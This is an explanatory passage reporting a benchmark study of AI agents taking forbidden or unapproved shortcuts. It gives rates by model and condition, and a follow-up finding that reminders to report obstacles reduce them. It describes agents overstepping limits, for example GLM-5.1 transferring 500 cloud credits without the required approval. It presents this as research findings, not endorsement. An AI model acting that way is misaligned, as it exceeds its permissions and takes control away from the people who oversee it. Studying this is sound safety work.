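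The researchers tested eight versions of every task and ran each model three times on each version, for 1,680 runs in total. They counted shortcuts by checking what had changed in the computer system, and manually added two cases from runs with technical faults. They call all these shortcuts instrumental behavior, although some are less general than acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

When the official method was available, the agents completed 98.9% of the tasks. They took a shortcut in 86 of all 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of those cases, taking shortcuts in 17.3% and 16.7% of their runs, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Models about equally able to do the work could therefore differ greatly in their tendency to take shortcuts.

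The reported rates imply the following counts for each version of the tasks:

| Shortcut | Other conditions | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Official method available | 4 |
| Forbidden | Agent told it is being watched | 6 |
| Forbidden | Critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden | Critical stakes described as existential | 3 |
| Unclear rules | Official method available | 14 |
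| Permitted and useful | Official method available | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Official method available | 1 |
| Forbidden | Official method blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official method raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. Raising the stakes made almost no difference. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official method worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. The overall figure of 5.1% therefore depends heavily on how many of the test conditions make a shortcut necessary, and it doesn't measure how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary use.

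The two versions that permitted the shortcut are the most informative about agency. Agents took it 17 times when it would help and once when it wouldn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that they sometimes chose it for its expected effect rather than merely copying a familiar action. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no good evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' intentions. Other AI models reviewed the records of the 86 cases and found support in 83 for the view that the agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official method first.

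A model that declines a shortcut may still have agency. In the cloud-credit task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both investigated the problem and tried the official steps. When the official method was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that 500 credits were still missing and that taking them required approval, and it left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later.

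Instructions can also change a model's inclination without changing its weights. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks, the agents took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official method was blocked. The number fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded them to report obstacles, and also when they stated the rule in the prompt or provided an approved way to report that the method was blocked. With only 18 runs in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

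A longer time horizon therefore doesn't imply a stronger inclination toward instrumental behavior. The two can move in opposite directions, as may have happened in the Olmo 3 lineage, where rewards rose while instrumental answers became rarer. To look for a trend in inclination, researchers would have to repeat the benchmark on successive versions from many developers. The ten models include only one clear pair of successive versions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but a model that took shortcuts 1.8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of taking none in that many runs.
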